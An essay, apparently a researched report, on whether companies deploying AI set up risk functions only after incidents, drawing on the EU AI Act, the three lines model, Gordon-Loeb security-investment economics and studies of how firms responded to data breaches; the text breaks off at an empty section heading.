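# Will ordinary companies build AI risk functions only after incidents force them to?

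## What an AI risk function is, and four versions of the claim

A risk function is the set of people, powers and procedures that a company uses to find, judge and limit one kind of risk. It is separate from the people who profit from taking that risk. Banks have risk functions for lending and trading, often under a chief risk officer, and they use a practice called model risk management to check the quantitative models they rely on. Many companies have a similar function for computer security under a chief information security officer. Companies now use AI to answer customers, sort job applicants and write software, and most use systems that another firm built. Whether they will set up risk functions for those systems before something goes wrong, or only once a failure forces them to, is an open question, partly because "forces" can mean several things.

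A company that uses AI in its work or products is a deployer. Take a retailer that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. The chatbot runs on a large language model from an AI developer, perhaps supplied through a software vendor. The retailer decides what the chatbot is for, which customer records it can read, whether it can issue refunds by itself and when it passes a customer to a human. The retailer cannot retrain the model and knows little about how the developer tested it.

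Developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, can add safeguards, halt a release or recall a model already on the market when its risk is unacceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Those steps affect everyone who uses the model, while the retailer's steps affect only its own customers. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives each firm the tasks for which it has, or could develop, the information and capability. Developers pass information down the supply chain, and deployers manage the risks of their own use.

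The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that commissions a chatbot and puts its own brand on it may therefore be both. It still counts as an ordinary company here because it does not build the underlying model.

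The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* gives an example that suggests the retailer could not simply leave the risk to the developer. A chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, while a staff member watches, is a low-risk use. The risk grows if the same chatbot runs around the clock with nobody watching and takes harder questions. The software is the same in both cases, and only the retailer knows how it is being used.

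### The parts of a working function

A working AI risk function has seven parts: a named owner, an inventory of AI systems, a review before use, the power to stop a system, monitoring, an incident log and a reporting line to the board. The first six have close counterparts in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published and is now revising.

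The owner is a specific person accountable for what the chatbot does. NIST's framework calls for documented roles and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The Australian Government adds that an accountable person needs defined authority, skilled staff and resources to carry out the role.

The inventory lists the AI systems the owner has to look after. In the Australian guidance, each entry records who is accountable for the system, its purpose, known limits, test results, risks and review dates. A retailer is unlikely to forget its chatbot, but it will probably have more trouble listing the AI features added to software it already uses, since nobody in the company decided to buy those features.

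Someone independent of the project should test the chatbot before it goes live and have a say in whether it launches. NIST recommends assessors who were not front-line developers of the system. A company deploying a vendor's chatbot may have no developers, so the nearest equivalent is someone outside the team that picked the vendor and hopes to save money with the product. That person might check whether the chatbot invents refund terms or shows one customer another's order.

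The power to stop a system matters most when stopping it is inconvenient. NIST's framework covers both how to switch off a system that departs from its intended use and who is responsible for doing so. For the retailer, this means someone on duty can turn off the chatbot on a Saturday night in December without first persuading the head of sales. It also means the retailer has a fallback, and NIST lists contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems.

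Monitoring continues after launch, because customers ask things that no tester thought of and the vendor may update the model. The incident log records what went wrong and what the company did about it. The Australian guidance also recommends reporting near misses and keeping deployers and developers in contact so that each learns of the other's problems. The line to the board lets whoever runs the function take a problem to the directors without permission from the executive whose project caused it.

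The EU's AI Act makes several of these parts legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the systems, and keep their logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Software that ranks job applicants would normally fall under these rules, while a chatbot for tracking parcels normally would not. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. Article 26 doesn't require a company-wide inventory or reports to the board, so a deployer could comply system by system and still have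 no risk function in the full sense.

### Who does what: the three lines model

The usual guide to who in a company should hold each part is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, publishes and revises. At the retailer, the first line is the customer service department, which runs the chatbot and so owns its risk. Risk, compliance and security staff form the second line. They supply expertise, monitor what the department does and challenge it. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

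The IIA uses "line" to mean a role, and people carry out these roles at the same time. The word is misleading because it suggests that a problem has to get past one line before it reaches the next. One team or even one person may combine the first two roles, but the model requires audit to be independent. The board hires and fires the head of audit and meets that person without management present, and auditors don't give assurance on any activity they recently ran.

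The second line has weaker protection. Its head may report directly to the board, and some financial regulators require this. But the IIA holds that second-line staff are part of management and never fully independent of it. The latest revision, which the IIA's *Statements of Position* page dates to July 8, 2026, keeps the basic division. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes second-line staff in the new text as keeping enough organizational separation to spot patterns and emerging risks, which is a modest standard. An AI risk function sits mostly in this second line, so its separation from the people who profit is always partial.

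In an opinion piece for ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, the lawyer and consultant Charles Cresson Wood says he thinks many companies have too little separation between promoting AI and overseeing its risks, because the same executive is responsible for both. He would appoint a separate AI risk officer who reports through risk management, compliance or legal. Although this is only one practitioner's opinion, the conflict of interest is clear enough, since an executive whose bonus depends on launching a chatbot is a poor judge of whether to delay it.

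### Substantive and symbolic measures

A company can have every part of an AI risk function on paper and still handle its risks as it did before. Research on corporate security distinguishes substantive measures, which change how a company handles a risk, from symbolic ones, which mainly show concern to outsiders. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a house, where a burglar alarm is substantive and a sticker advertising an alarm is symbolic. The paper applies the distinction to hiring after a data breach, when cybersecurity staff can treat the root cause, while public relations and legal staff deal mostly with the symptoms.

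The distinction carries over to AI with some adjustment. A published set of AI principles is close to the sticker, and so is a "head of responsible AI" with no staff and no say over launches. Policies are especially easy to produce, since Wood's own book offers more than 175 ready-made ones for companies to edit and republish. A tester whose objection can delay a launch is close to the alarm. Legal staff are harder to place than in the breach case. A lawyer who drafts an apology treats a symptom, but one who gets a vendor to agree by contract to give prompt notice of model changes has altered the risk itself. Bana and colleagues call legal hiring only "relatively more symbolic", and that caution seems right for AI.

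The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for five kinds of evidence of human oversight: a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. It warns deployers that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." The record is the hardest evidence to fake. Over a few years, a risk function with real power should leave traces, such as a delayed product launch or a rejected vendor.

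Symbolic measures can be useful. A title without powers gives employees someone to complain to, and a later chief executive can add powers to it. But counting titles and policies will show far more risk management than counting staff and vetoes, so whether ordinary companies build AI risk functions only after incidents may depend on which measure is used.

### Four versions of the claim

The claim that companies build risk functions only after incidents force them to has at least four versions. An incident here is a failure or attack that causes a loss or harm, and a shock is an incident or crisis large enough to change the behavior of many companies. All four versions are about what most companies do, so one retailer that builds a risk function before an incident would not refute any of them.

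In the *own-incident version*, a company builds a risk function only after it suffers a loss itself. For example, the retailer's chatbot promises refunds that the shop does not owe, the shop has to pay, and then it hires someone to test chatbots. The clearest evidence against this version would be that companies that have never had an incident build risk functions at about the same rate as companies that have. Comparing only the victims before and after their incidents proves little, because the whole economy may be hiring such staff at the time. Evidence that victims rarely build risk functions either would also count against this version.

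In the *sector version*, a company acts after an incident somewhere else in its sector. This claim is less damning, since learning from another firm's loss does a company less harm than suffering one, and NIST includes public incident reports among the evidence that companies should use to judge their own risks. The claim is false if a prominent failure at one retailer doesn't change other retailers' spending and staffing. It is also false if companies in untouched sectors build risk functions just as fast over the same months, because a general trend would then explain the change. With AI, it isn't obvious what counts as a sector. A retailer and a hospital may run chatbots on the same model, and a fault in that model matters to both of them, and more to the retailer than a rival shop's badly written refund policy does.

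The *legal version* of the claim is that a company acts only when a law or supervisor, responding to a crisis, compels it to. Two kinds of evidence would count against this. If many companies that no mandate covers have functions with real powers, compulsion is not necessary. If lawmakers impose a mandate before any crisis and companies comply, compulsion may be necessary but the crisis is not. A rule can influence companies before it takes effect, so a company that prepares in 2026 for duties that begin in December 2027 is still acting because of the law.

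In the *substance version*, a company creates titles and policies early but adds staff and power only after a shock. This is the hardest version to test, because titles are public and powers mostly are not. Job advertisements help a little, since they show where a company intends to spend money. Companies that have had no shock, but whose AI risk staff have budgets and have delayed or stopped projects, would be evidence against this version. So would companies that respond to a shock only by adding titles, because the claim is also that shocks bring real power.

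The versions can be true at the same time. After a crisis, a bank may act because a rival failed or because its supervisor is about to write a rule, and the two look alike from outside. Timing helps tell them apart. If risk functions grow before the rule, and do so even in companies it will never cover, that supports the sector version. Growth that starts with the rule and is limited to the companies it covers supports the legal one. Many rules apply only above a certain company size, so comparing firms just above and just below the threshold is useful.

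## Why a company may wait for a loss before it acts

A company without an AI risk function may have correctly decided that one isn't worth the cost yet. That depends on how likely an incident is, how much it would cost and how far a risk function would reduce either. Economists have studied this calculation closely for computer security, where, as with AI risk, the benefit is a loss that never happens and so can't be observed. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) points out that security spending therefore competes badly for money against projects that bring in visible revenue.

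### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company is deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v, the "vulnerability". L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all, so vL is the loss the company should expect if it does nothing. If it spends an amount z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). The net benefit is

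[v − S(z, v)]L − z

or the fall in the probability of a successful attack, times L, minus the cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar helps, but by less than the dollar before it. The best spend, z*, is the point at which the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−S_z(z*, v)L = 1

Here S_z is the rate at which S changes as spending rises. The formula has a minus sign because S_z is negative. If even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

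Suppose an attack would certainly succeed without extra protection (v = 1), L is $400,000, and S equals v/(αz + 1) with α = 0.00001. The first $100,000 of spending halves the expected loss, which saves $200,000. A second $100,000 would save only about $67,000 more. The company should therefore stop at $100,000, which is a quarter of the original expected loss, and accept the remaining expected loss of $200,000.

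Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. In both, the best spend is below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the result to every formula in which each new dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the dollar before it, or by a smaller one. To prove this, let R be the expected loss that remains after the best spend, z*. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, a share of 1/R. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the original expected loss vL was at least R·e^(z*/R). If u = z*/R, then z* is at most vL·u·e^(−u), which is at most vL/e because u·e^(−u) never exceeds 1/e.

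The cap fails when each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the last. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson uses the formula v(1 − z/b)^k, in which spending a finite sum b removes the risk entirely. The best level of spending can then approach 50% of the expected loss. This remains true when Willemson adjusts the end of the curve to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Relaxing one of the smoothness conditions can raise the figure to nearly 100%. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a company may also sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss when it faces an attacker who weighs costs and gains.

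So the 37% figure is a poor guide to budgets. The more reliable lesson is that a company should tolerate some risk and compare its spending with the reduction in expected loss, rather than with the worst-case loss.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that the company cannot withdraw from the risky activity, whereas a retailer can decide not to use a chatbot. The second is that the company already has some security staff and can add to their work a dollar at a time. A company that has never tested an AI system has to pay for somebody who can test one before it gets any benefit. Gordon and Loeb note that such fixed costs raise the best total spend as a share of expected loss, and that the company should spend nothing if they are high enough.

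### When one incident should change the decision

An AI risk function that costs $500,000 a year and halves the chance of a $20 million incident is worth its cost only if the yearly chance without it is above 5%. At 5%, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and the function saves half of that, which equals its cost. Spending half the expected loss exceeds the 37% cap, but the cap doesn't apply because this function comes in only one size.

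Few companies know p for their AI systems, so it matters how they estimate it. Suppose two companies both put it at 1%, but one is confident and the other is unsure. A Beta distribution, the usual way to describe a belief about an unknown probability, can represent both beliefs. In Beta(a, b), a works like a count of past incidents and b like a count of years without an incident, and the estimate is a/(a + b). The confident company holds Beta(1, 99), as if it had seen one incident in 100 years. The unsure company holds Beta(0.1, 9.9), which also gives 1% but is equivalent to only ten years of experience. Under Bayes' rule, a year with an incident adds one to a, and a year without an incident adds one to b.

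| | Confident company | Unsure company |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1/100 = 1% | 0.1/10 = 1% |
| After its own incident in one year | 2/101 ≈ 2% | 1.1/11 = 10% |
| After one incident among ten similar companies in one year | 2/110 ≈ 1.8% | 1.1/20 = 5.5% |

Only the unsure company crosses the 5% line, whether the incident is its own or another company's. The function would save it $1 million a year after its own incident and $550,000 after another company's, which is just enough to justify having it. The confident company would save about $200,000 at most, so it is right to carry on without one. It would change its mind only after an incident in each of five successive years.

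A company that builds a risk function straight after an incident may therefore have learned something from it, and isn't necessarily panicking now or careless before. By the same arithmetic, a company that starts with an estimate of 6% should build one immediately rather than wait.

The result for another company's loss depends heavily on which companies the unsure company regards as similar, and on whether it counts those that had no incident, which don't make the news. If it sees one incident among twenty similar companies instead of ten, its estimate rises only to 3.7% and it doesn't build a risk function. A retailer that reads about an incident with a rival's chatbot and forgets the many chatbots that caused no trouble will overreact.

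A typical deployer is probably more like the unsure company, because AI systems are new to most deployers and their uses change quickly. There is a hint of this in computer security, where the evidence is much older. In a survey that Gordon and colleagues sent to about 1,600 organizations for the *Reducing the Challenges* project, chief financial officers were less optimistic than technology and security chiefs about anticipating breaches and estimating their cost. If AI estimates are at least as uncertain, a few incidents should lead many companies to act. Companies that are new to AI should also respond more strongly to an incident than those with a long record, and a company should respond more to a failure at a firm that uses the same model or vendor. Researchers could check both predictions with job advertisements and dates of adoption.

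Gordon and Loeb assume a company cares only about average outcomes, but its size matters too. A large bank could easily absorb a $20 million loss that could close a regional retailer. The retailer would therefore have reason to build a risk function even below the 5% line, if it could afford the $500,000.

An incident can also signal that the danger has risen. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that cyberattacks come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software. In the model, each attack raises the chance of another, and the effect then fades, so the company should spend more after an attack even if the attack failed. This probably carries over to AI incidents that involve attackers, for example when criminals share a trick for making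 chatbots reveal customer records. It has little bearing on a chatbot that invents refund terms by itself. Where the model applies, spending should rise sharply after an incident and then fall, and the fall wouldn't mean that the company had lost interest.

### Harm that falls on others

The calculation so far counts only the company's own losses. Suppose the $20 million incident also costs customers $20 million, which the company never has to repay. If the company counted both losses, a risk function would be worth having at a yearly chance of 2.5%. A company that counts only its own loss and estimates a 3% chance will rationally go without one, although the function would save the company and its customers an average of $600,000 a year combined and cost $500,000. An incident raises the company's estimate of the probability, but the company still leaves out its customers' losses.

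Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, find that counting harm to others raises a company's best level of security spending by at most 37% of that expected harm, under their model's assumptions. This can still be a large sum when outsiders bear most of the damage. Companies don't seem to make the adjustment voluntarily. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed for *Reducing the Challenges* gave little, if any, weight to harm to others when they set security budgets.

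Protection can also benefit others. In Lelarge's model of connected computers, each user who installs protection makes infection less likely for everyone but pays the full price. Users who act in their own interest always invest too little, and in some cases their incentive to invest falls as more of the others invest. Testing a shared AI model is somewhat similar. A retailer that finds and reports a fault in a vendor's chatbot helps all the vendor's other customers, including the retailer's rivals, so each customer has a reason to leave the testing to someone else.

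Companies that deploy AI can be expected to have the strongest controls where a failure costs them money. A retailer is likely to watch a chatbot that can issue refunds more closely than software that ranks job applicants, because a wrongly rejected applicant bears the loss and may never learn about it. This is one of the easier predictions to check, since a researcher can compare who tests each system, how often, and who can turn it off within the same company. Controls on hiring software are also likely to tighten where courts make employers pay for its mistakes. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to gauge how far the law already makes companies bear the costs that their computer security failures impose on others. The size of the harm to outsiders is much harder to measure because the people harmed may not know about it, which also makes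 it easy for companies to ignore.

### The value of delay

A company that estimates the probabilities correctly and bears all the losses may still do better to wait. Gordon and colleagues give a made-up example in *Reducing the Challenges*. A company is considering a security contract that costs $1,000,000 for the year or any part of it, with no refund. The contract is equally likely to save $40,000 or $200,000 a month, and the company will know which after one month. If it signs now, it can expect to save $120,000 a month for twelve months, a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it signs only if the savings turn out to be high, and then gains eleven months of $200,000 less the fee, or $1,200,000. That happens half the time, so waiting gains $600,000 on average, which is $160,000 more than signing now, although the company goes unprotected for the first month.

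The option to wait is worth more when the payoff is less certain and the spending is harder to undo. If the company could get its money back, it would have no reason to wait.

In the example, one month settles the question, but that isn't true of rare, large incidents. After a quiet year, the unsure company's estimate falls only from 1% to 0.9%. Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is a poor strategy when the company would learn mainly by losing $20 million.

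A company that waits can learn more about the controls. Its vendor may add a check that the company would otherwise have built. A tool for testing question-and-answer chatbots may be of little use once the chatbot can act on a customer's account. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) argues that a single-period investment model, like Gordon and Loeb's, can't account for a new technology that changes what security spending buys. The same objection applies with some force to AI, where a company may replace the underlying AI model more than once a year.

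If companies are waiting because delay has value, they should be putting off what they can't undo, such as long contracts and specialized software, but going ahead with what is cheap and useful under any technology: a named owner, a list of AI systems, an incident log, and a way to turn a chatbot off. A survey asking companies which parts they set up first could test this. If they have bought expensive tools but have no list of AI systems, or have neither, the value of delay is a weak explanation for their behavior.

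Information from other companies can shorten the wait. In a second version of the example, the company joins a group whose members report their breaches to one another, which lets it predict with 85% accuracy whether its savings will be high or low. It signs at once if it predicts high savings and waits a month if it predicts low savings, for an average gain of $646,000. This is better than always waiting, and would be at any accuracy above about 72%. This suggests that deployers that share AI incident reports will build risk functions sooner. That would be hard to prove, though, because companies that join such groups are probably more careful to begin with.

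### Disaster myopia

The explanations so far assume that companies judge the odds sensibly. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986), Guttentag and Herring doubted that banks did. They were writing after the debt crisis of 1982, when several countries struggled to repay foreign loans. In December 1982, nine of the largest American banks had loans to Brazil equal to 49% of their capital and loans to Mexico equal to 45%. Guttentag and Herring define disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of shocks, and they trace it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so their estimate falls as time passes after a disaster. And once a probability seems low enough, managers treat it as zero.

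Competition doesn't necessarily correct the error of ignoring a rare danger. A bank that charges borrowers more to cover the danger loses business to banks that don't, and those banks may survive for decades before the danger arrives. A retailer that tests its chatbot for three months before launching it pays staff to answer questions in the meantime, while rivals that launch sooner save those wages.

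Guttentag and Herring also list conditions that discourage companies from finding out about rare risks. One is pay that rewards short-term results, especially for managers who expect to move on before anything happens. Another is the belief that the company could cut its exposure quickly if the danger rose. This belief comes naturally with AI, because a company can switch off a chatbot. But switching it off won't undo a leak of customer records, and the company may no longer employ the people who used to answer customers' questions.

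Disaster myopia predicts that deployers' attention will fade during quiet years and jump after a vivid failure, even one that reveals little about their own risk. Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a shock, because the true probability remains unknown. They also note that a careful Bayesian would behave in much the same way when shocks are far apart. The unsure company's estimate, for example, falls from 1% to 0.5% over ten quiet years without any error in its reasoning.

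How long companies keep their AI risk functions after an incident is a partial test for disaster myopia. After its own incident, the unsure company's estimate is 10%, and it would take eleven years without another incident to bring it back down to 5%. If companies dismantle these functions two or three years after the failures that prompted them, they are forgetting faster than the evidence justifies. That would suggest disaster myopia, unless the old system is no longer in use or the danger was a passing burst of attacks.

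A better check can be made now, by asking a company which AI systems it uses and roughly what a failure in each would cost. Guttentag and Herring regard a lack of information about exposure as a good sign that nobody has thought about the probability of a shock. A company that has chosen to wait on any of the sensible grounds should be able to answer, and one that can't hasn't calculated whether waiting makes sense.

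## How companies respond to security breaches, their own and others'

An incident should change a company's mind about a risk mainly when the company was unsure about it beforehand. Computer security is a good place to check whether companies behave this way, because American companies have announced thousands of breaches and researchers can compare what those companies did next with what other companies did in the same months.

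### Citicorp in 1995 and Target in 2014

Citicorp seems to have created the first post of chief information security officer (CISO) in response to a theft. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, an interview with Steve Katz, hackers broke into the system that Citicorp's corporate customers used to move money and made about $11 million in illegal transfers. The bank discovered this in June 1994, alerted the banks that had received the money, and lost only $400,000. Its board told the chief executive to find someone to run security, and in 1995 Citicorp hired Katz. In ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), Katz says that nobody had used the title before.

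Citicorp hired Katz before it told the public about the theft. He told Cybersecurity Ventures that he learned only after signing that the bank would announce it a month after he started. So the board acted before any newspaper pressed it to do so, although it knew the story would come out. Katz went on to hire about 600 full-time and part-time staff around the world, and he visited the bank's 20 largest customers to explain what had gone wrong.

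These accounts rest mostly on Katz's own memory, decades later, and a claim to be first is hard to prove. Katz was also doing security work before he had the title, having set up a security department at another bank, Morgan Guaranty, in 1984. When a demonstration found viruses on some of that bank's computers, he asked the board what would happen to a trade if the sixes and sevens on a trader's screen turned into nines. The board immediately gave him $400,000 for anti-virus software. Morgan Guaranty had found an infection but hadn't yet lost money from it, and it already employed someone who could explain the danger to the directors in terms they understood.

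Some large companies outside banking took a long time to adopt the title of CISO. Late in 2013 hackers broke into Target, then the third-largest American retailer, and took the numbers of at least 40 million payment cards, along with 70 million other pieces of customer information. The following June, 19 years after Citicorp hired Katz, Target gave the newly created post of CISO to Brad Maiorino, according to Reuters' *Target appoints GM exec to help oversee security efforts* (2014). Maiorino had been the security chief at General Electric and then at General Motors, so big manufacturers had the post before Target did. Target's case suggests that companies wait for a disaster. It is less clear why the manufacturers created the post, and they may not have waited for one.

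Creating the new job was only part of Target's response. In the announcement of the appointment, Target (2014) listed changes it had already made, such as better monitoring, dividing up its network and restricting which programs could run on its tills. The company also announced $100 million of spending on its systems and later reported $292 million in expenses from the breach, according to *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018). These measures were substantial, but Maiorino reported to the chief information officer, the executive who runs the company's computer systems. SecurityWeek calls this the most common arrangement, and Katz thought it a mistake. The chief information officer's job is to introduce new systems, which often weakens security. If the CISO objects, the chief information officer will usually prevail, because they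 can fire the CISO.

### What a breach does to hiring

Bana and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether Target was typical. They matched a public list of data breaches to about 200 million online job ads that American employers posted between 2010 and 2020. This gave them 1,435 organizations with a listed breach and 87,628 without one.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a breached company's advertising with the change at never-breached companies over the same period. In simplified form, they estimated

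Job = βD + company effect + year effect + industry-and-month effect + error

Job is 1 if the company advertises at least one security job in a given month and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for a breached company in the months after its breach and 0 otherwise. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, such as size, and the other two effects remove general growth and seasonal patterns. β is the remaining change associated with the breach. Because the breaches happened at different times, a single outside event is unlikely to explain all the changes that followed them. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the breaches, and Bana and colleagues found no measurable difference between the groups' trends in the months before the breaches.

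After a breach, a company was 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in a given month. It was also 2.1 points more likely to advertise a legal or public relations job, and Bana and colleagues consider this kind of hiring the more symbolic response. Advertising for unrelated jobs did not measurably change. The table gives the estimates for different kinds of breach.

| Breaches included | Security jobs | Legal and public relations jobs |
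|---|---|---|
| All | +2.1 points | +2.1 points |
| Hacks and card fraud | +3.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Lost or stolen paper and portable devices | +1.1 points, not distinguishable from zero | +1.0 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Heavy press coverage | +6.6 points | No measurable change |
| Heavy online searching | +6.0 points | No measurable change |

The estimate for lost paper and devices supports a causal reading, since a company that loses a box of files has little reason to hire a network specialist. But this support is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error runs from roughly −1 to +3 points. The true effect could be zero or as large as the average for all breaches.

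Breached companies advertised a security job in 25% of months over the whole period, so a rise of 2.1 percentage points is an increase of about one-twelfth. The average number of security advertisements rose by about 0.4 a month, for companies that typically posted about three. The extra hiring across security, public relations and legal jobs comes to about $62,000 a year in wages for the average breached company, which is probably less than the cost of one experienced security specialist, so Target's response was far from typical.

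Never-breached companies advertised a security job in only 7.5% of months, but the gap between them and the breached companies mostly reflects size. The breached companies posted about 129 job advertisements of all kinds a month, and the never-breached ones about 11. Security jobs made up roughly 2.5% of all advertisements at the breached companies and 2.8% at the others. About two-thirds of the never-breached companies advertised at least one security job during the period. These figures are a serious problem for the version of the claim in which a company acts only after a loss of its own.

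It isn't decisive, because the study defines security jobs broadly, including database administrators, systems analysts and network support staff, whom a growing company needs anyway. For information security analysts, the job closest to a risk function, the rise after a breach was only 0.8 points. Advertising for a database administrator doesn't show that anyone at the company has the power to stop a risky project.

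The companies were also slow to respond. Bana and colleagues found no measurable change in the first two months after the announcement, then a rise of about three points from the third month. The delay may simply reflect the time it takes to agree on a budget and write a job advertisement. Legal and public relations hiring followed much the same timetable, which is surprising if companies hire those people to handle the immediate embarrassment. The comparison ends about six months after the breach, too early to show whether the new staff stayed.

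A company can also respond by training its existing staff or paying an outside security firm, which wouldn't appear in job advertisements and would make the true reaction larger than the estimate. Bana and colleagues doubt that it is much larger, since earlier research also found little extra spending on security technology after breaches. They also report that service companies responded, while manufacturers, builders and other producers of goods didn't. The sample included only about 64 breached goods producers, so the difference could easily be noise.

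### Boards and executives

Besides hiring, companies can respond to a breach by making changes at board and executive level, where many of the most important parts of a risk function sit. Kamiya and colleagues studied cyberattacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2014 and found that the companies attacked became more likely to increase their boards' oversight of risk. They also cut the bonus share of the chief executive's pay and replaced some stock options with restricted shares. Options encourage more risk-taking than shares because their holders gain when the share price rises but lose less than shareholders when it collapses.

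In the paper's simple model, a company that learns nothing new about its risks from an attack should repair the damage and carry on as before. It should change its policies, for example by spending more on risk management and taking fewer risks elsewhere, only if the attack changes its estimate of future losses. This matches the difference between the confident company and the unsure one in the previous section. Since the victims did change their policies, Kamiya and colleagues conclude that boards raised their estimates of the danger. They say the directors may have been learning sensibly or reacting emotionally to something they had thought almost impossible.

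The size of the loss probably matters too. On average, a victim's share price fell 0.76% over three days, relative to what the market would predict. But only attacks that took personal financial information, such as card or social security numbers, produced a clear fall, of 1.12% or about $607 million for the average company affected. Investors barely reacted to other attacks. Victims' share prices fell about six percentage points further where there was no evidence that the board paid attention to risk. Investors may therefore react less harshly to an incident if the company already has a board risk committee, which gives directors who know about this pattern a selfish reason to set one up early.

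Some boards also add directors who understand computers. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a study of 3,811 listed American companies between 2010 and 2021, finds that boards tended to gain directors with IT degrees in the one to three years after a cyberattack. Malware attacks produced the strongest response. But such directors were rare, holding only 0.9% of board seats even in services and finance, where they were most common. An increase from so few can be statistically significant and still leave nearly every breached company without one. Counting degrees also misses directors who ran a security department without having studied computing.

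Firing an executive is a quick way to respond to a breach. In an article for the LSE's business review, Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng report that in their 2019 study of 348 large companies, chief information officers were more likely to leave after breaches that came from faulty or badly protected systems, but not after fraud by insiders or careless mistakes such as losing a laptop. That suggests boards at least try to work out who was responsible. Other researchers have found no increase in executive departures, and *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* describes the evidence as mixed. Banker and Feng warn that a dismissal may be purely symbolic if the company changes nothing else.

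### How breach-notification laws made breaches visible

Bana and colleagues found the largest effects after breaches that received heavy press coverage. Companies were then 6.6 percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, about three times the average effect, but their legal and public relations hiring did not measurably rise. The pattern was almost the same for breaches that many people searched for online.

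Publicity may not be the cause, because journalists write more about worse breaches. Bana and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between press coverage and the number of records lost, after leaving out the 21 breaches of more than a million records. But the number of records is a crude measure of severity. Forty thousand medical files can do more harm than a million email addresses, and an easily preventable failure makes a better story than bad luck. Reporters also prefer well-known companies, which may be better able to hire. Publicity probably has some effect of its own, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

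Companies would have kept many of these breaches secret if the law had let them. The theft from Citicorp became public when the FBI sought the extradition of its main suspect. California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. The laws require companies to tell people when someone may have obtained certain sensitive data about them. Some states require this within 30 to 60 days of discovering the breach. Many companies must also notify the state's attorney general, and some states publish the notices.

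In 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that traded in personal data, wrote to about 35,000 Californians to tell them that criminals had obtained their records. California was the only state with a law in force that required companies to do this. After an outcry that people in other states had not been told, ChoicePoint wrote to roughly 110,000 of them too. The incident, which came to light because of California's law, helped lead many other states to pass their own laws soon afterwards.

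Notification also left a record of breaches. The list that Bana and colleagues used comes largely from state attorneys general and the federal health department, and covers more than 9,000 breaches between 2005 and 2019. Newspapers can report from such notices, customers can search for a company's name, and directors of other companies in the industry can ask their staff whether the same thing could happen to them. Researchers can do this kind of study for data breaches largely because notification laws produced the data.

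Companies can lose less market value after a breach by announcing it when other news is heavy. Bana and colleagues cite research by Foerderer and Schuetz, who found that some companies do this, and that the median company's loss fell from $347 million to $85 million when competing news was unusually heavy. Bana and colleagues also cite Greenwood and Vaaler, who found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed notification laws. That finding may understate the laws' effect, because increased reporting can hide a real decline in breaches.

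Announcing a breach promptly may serve a company better in the long run. NTU's *When a Data Breach Hits, Speed Matters More Than Ever* (2026) summarizes a study of 485 breaches at listed American companies. Companies whose security received more favorable press coverage in the six months after a breach had less company-specific volatility in their share prices, especially if they had disclosed the breach quickly. But investors can't inspect a company's defenses, so they rely on signs such as new technology, specialist hires and certificates. A company that wins good coverage with a symbolic measure such as a certificate may therefore gain as much as one that has fixed the fault.

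Breach notification laws generally cover only sensitive personal data, such as a name together with a social security number or card details, and many AI failures don't involve such data. A retailer would probably have to tell customers if its chatbot leaked their names and card details, but these laws would not require it to tell anyone if the chatbot gave thousands of customers the wrong refund terms.

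### Responding to another company's breach

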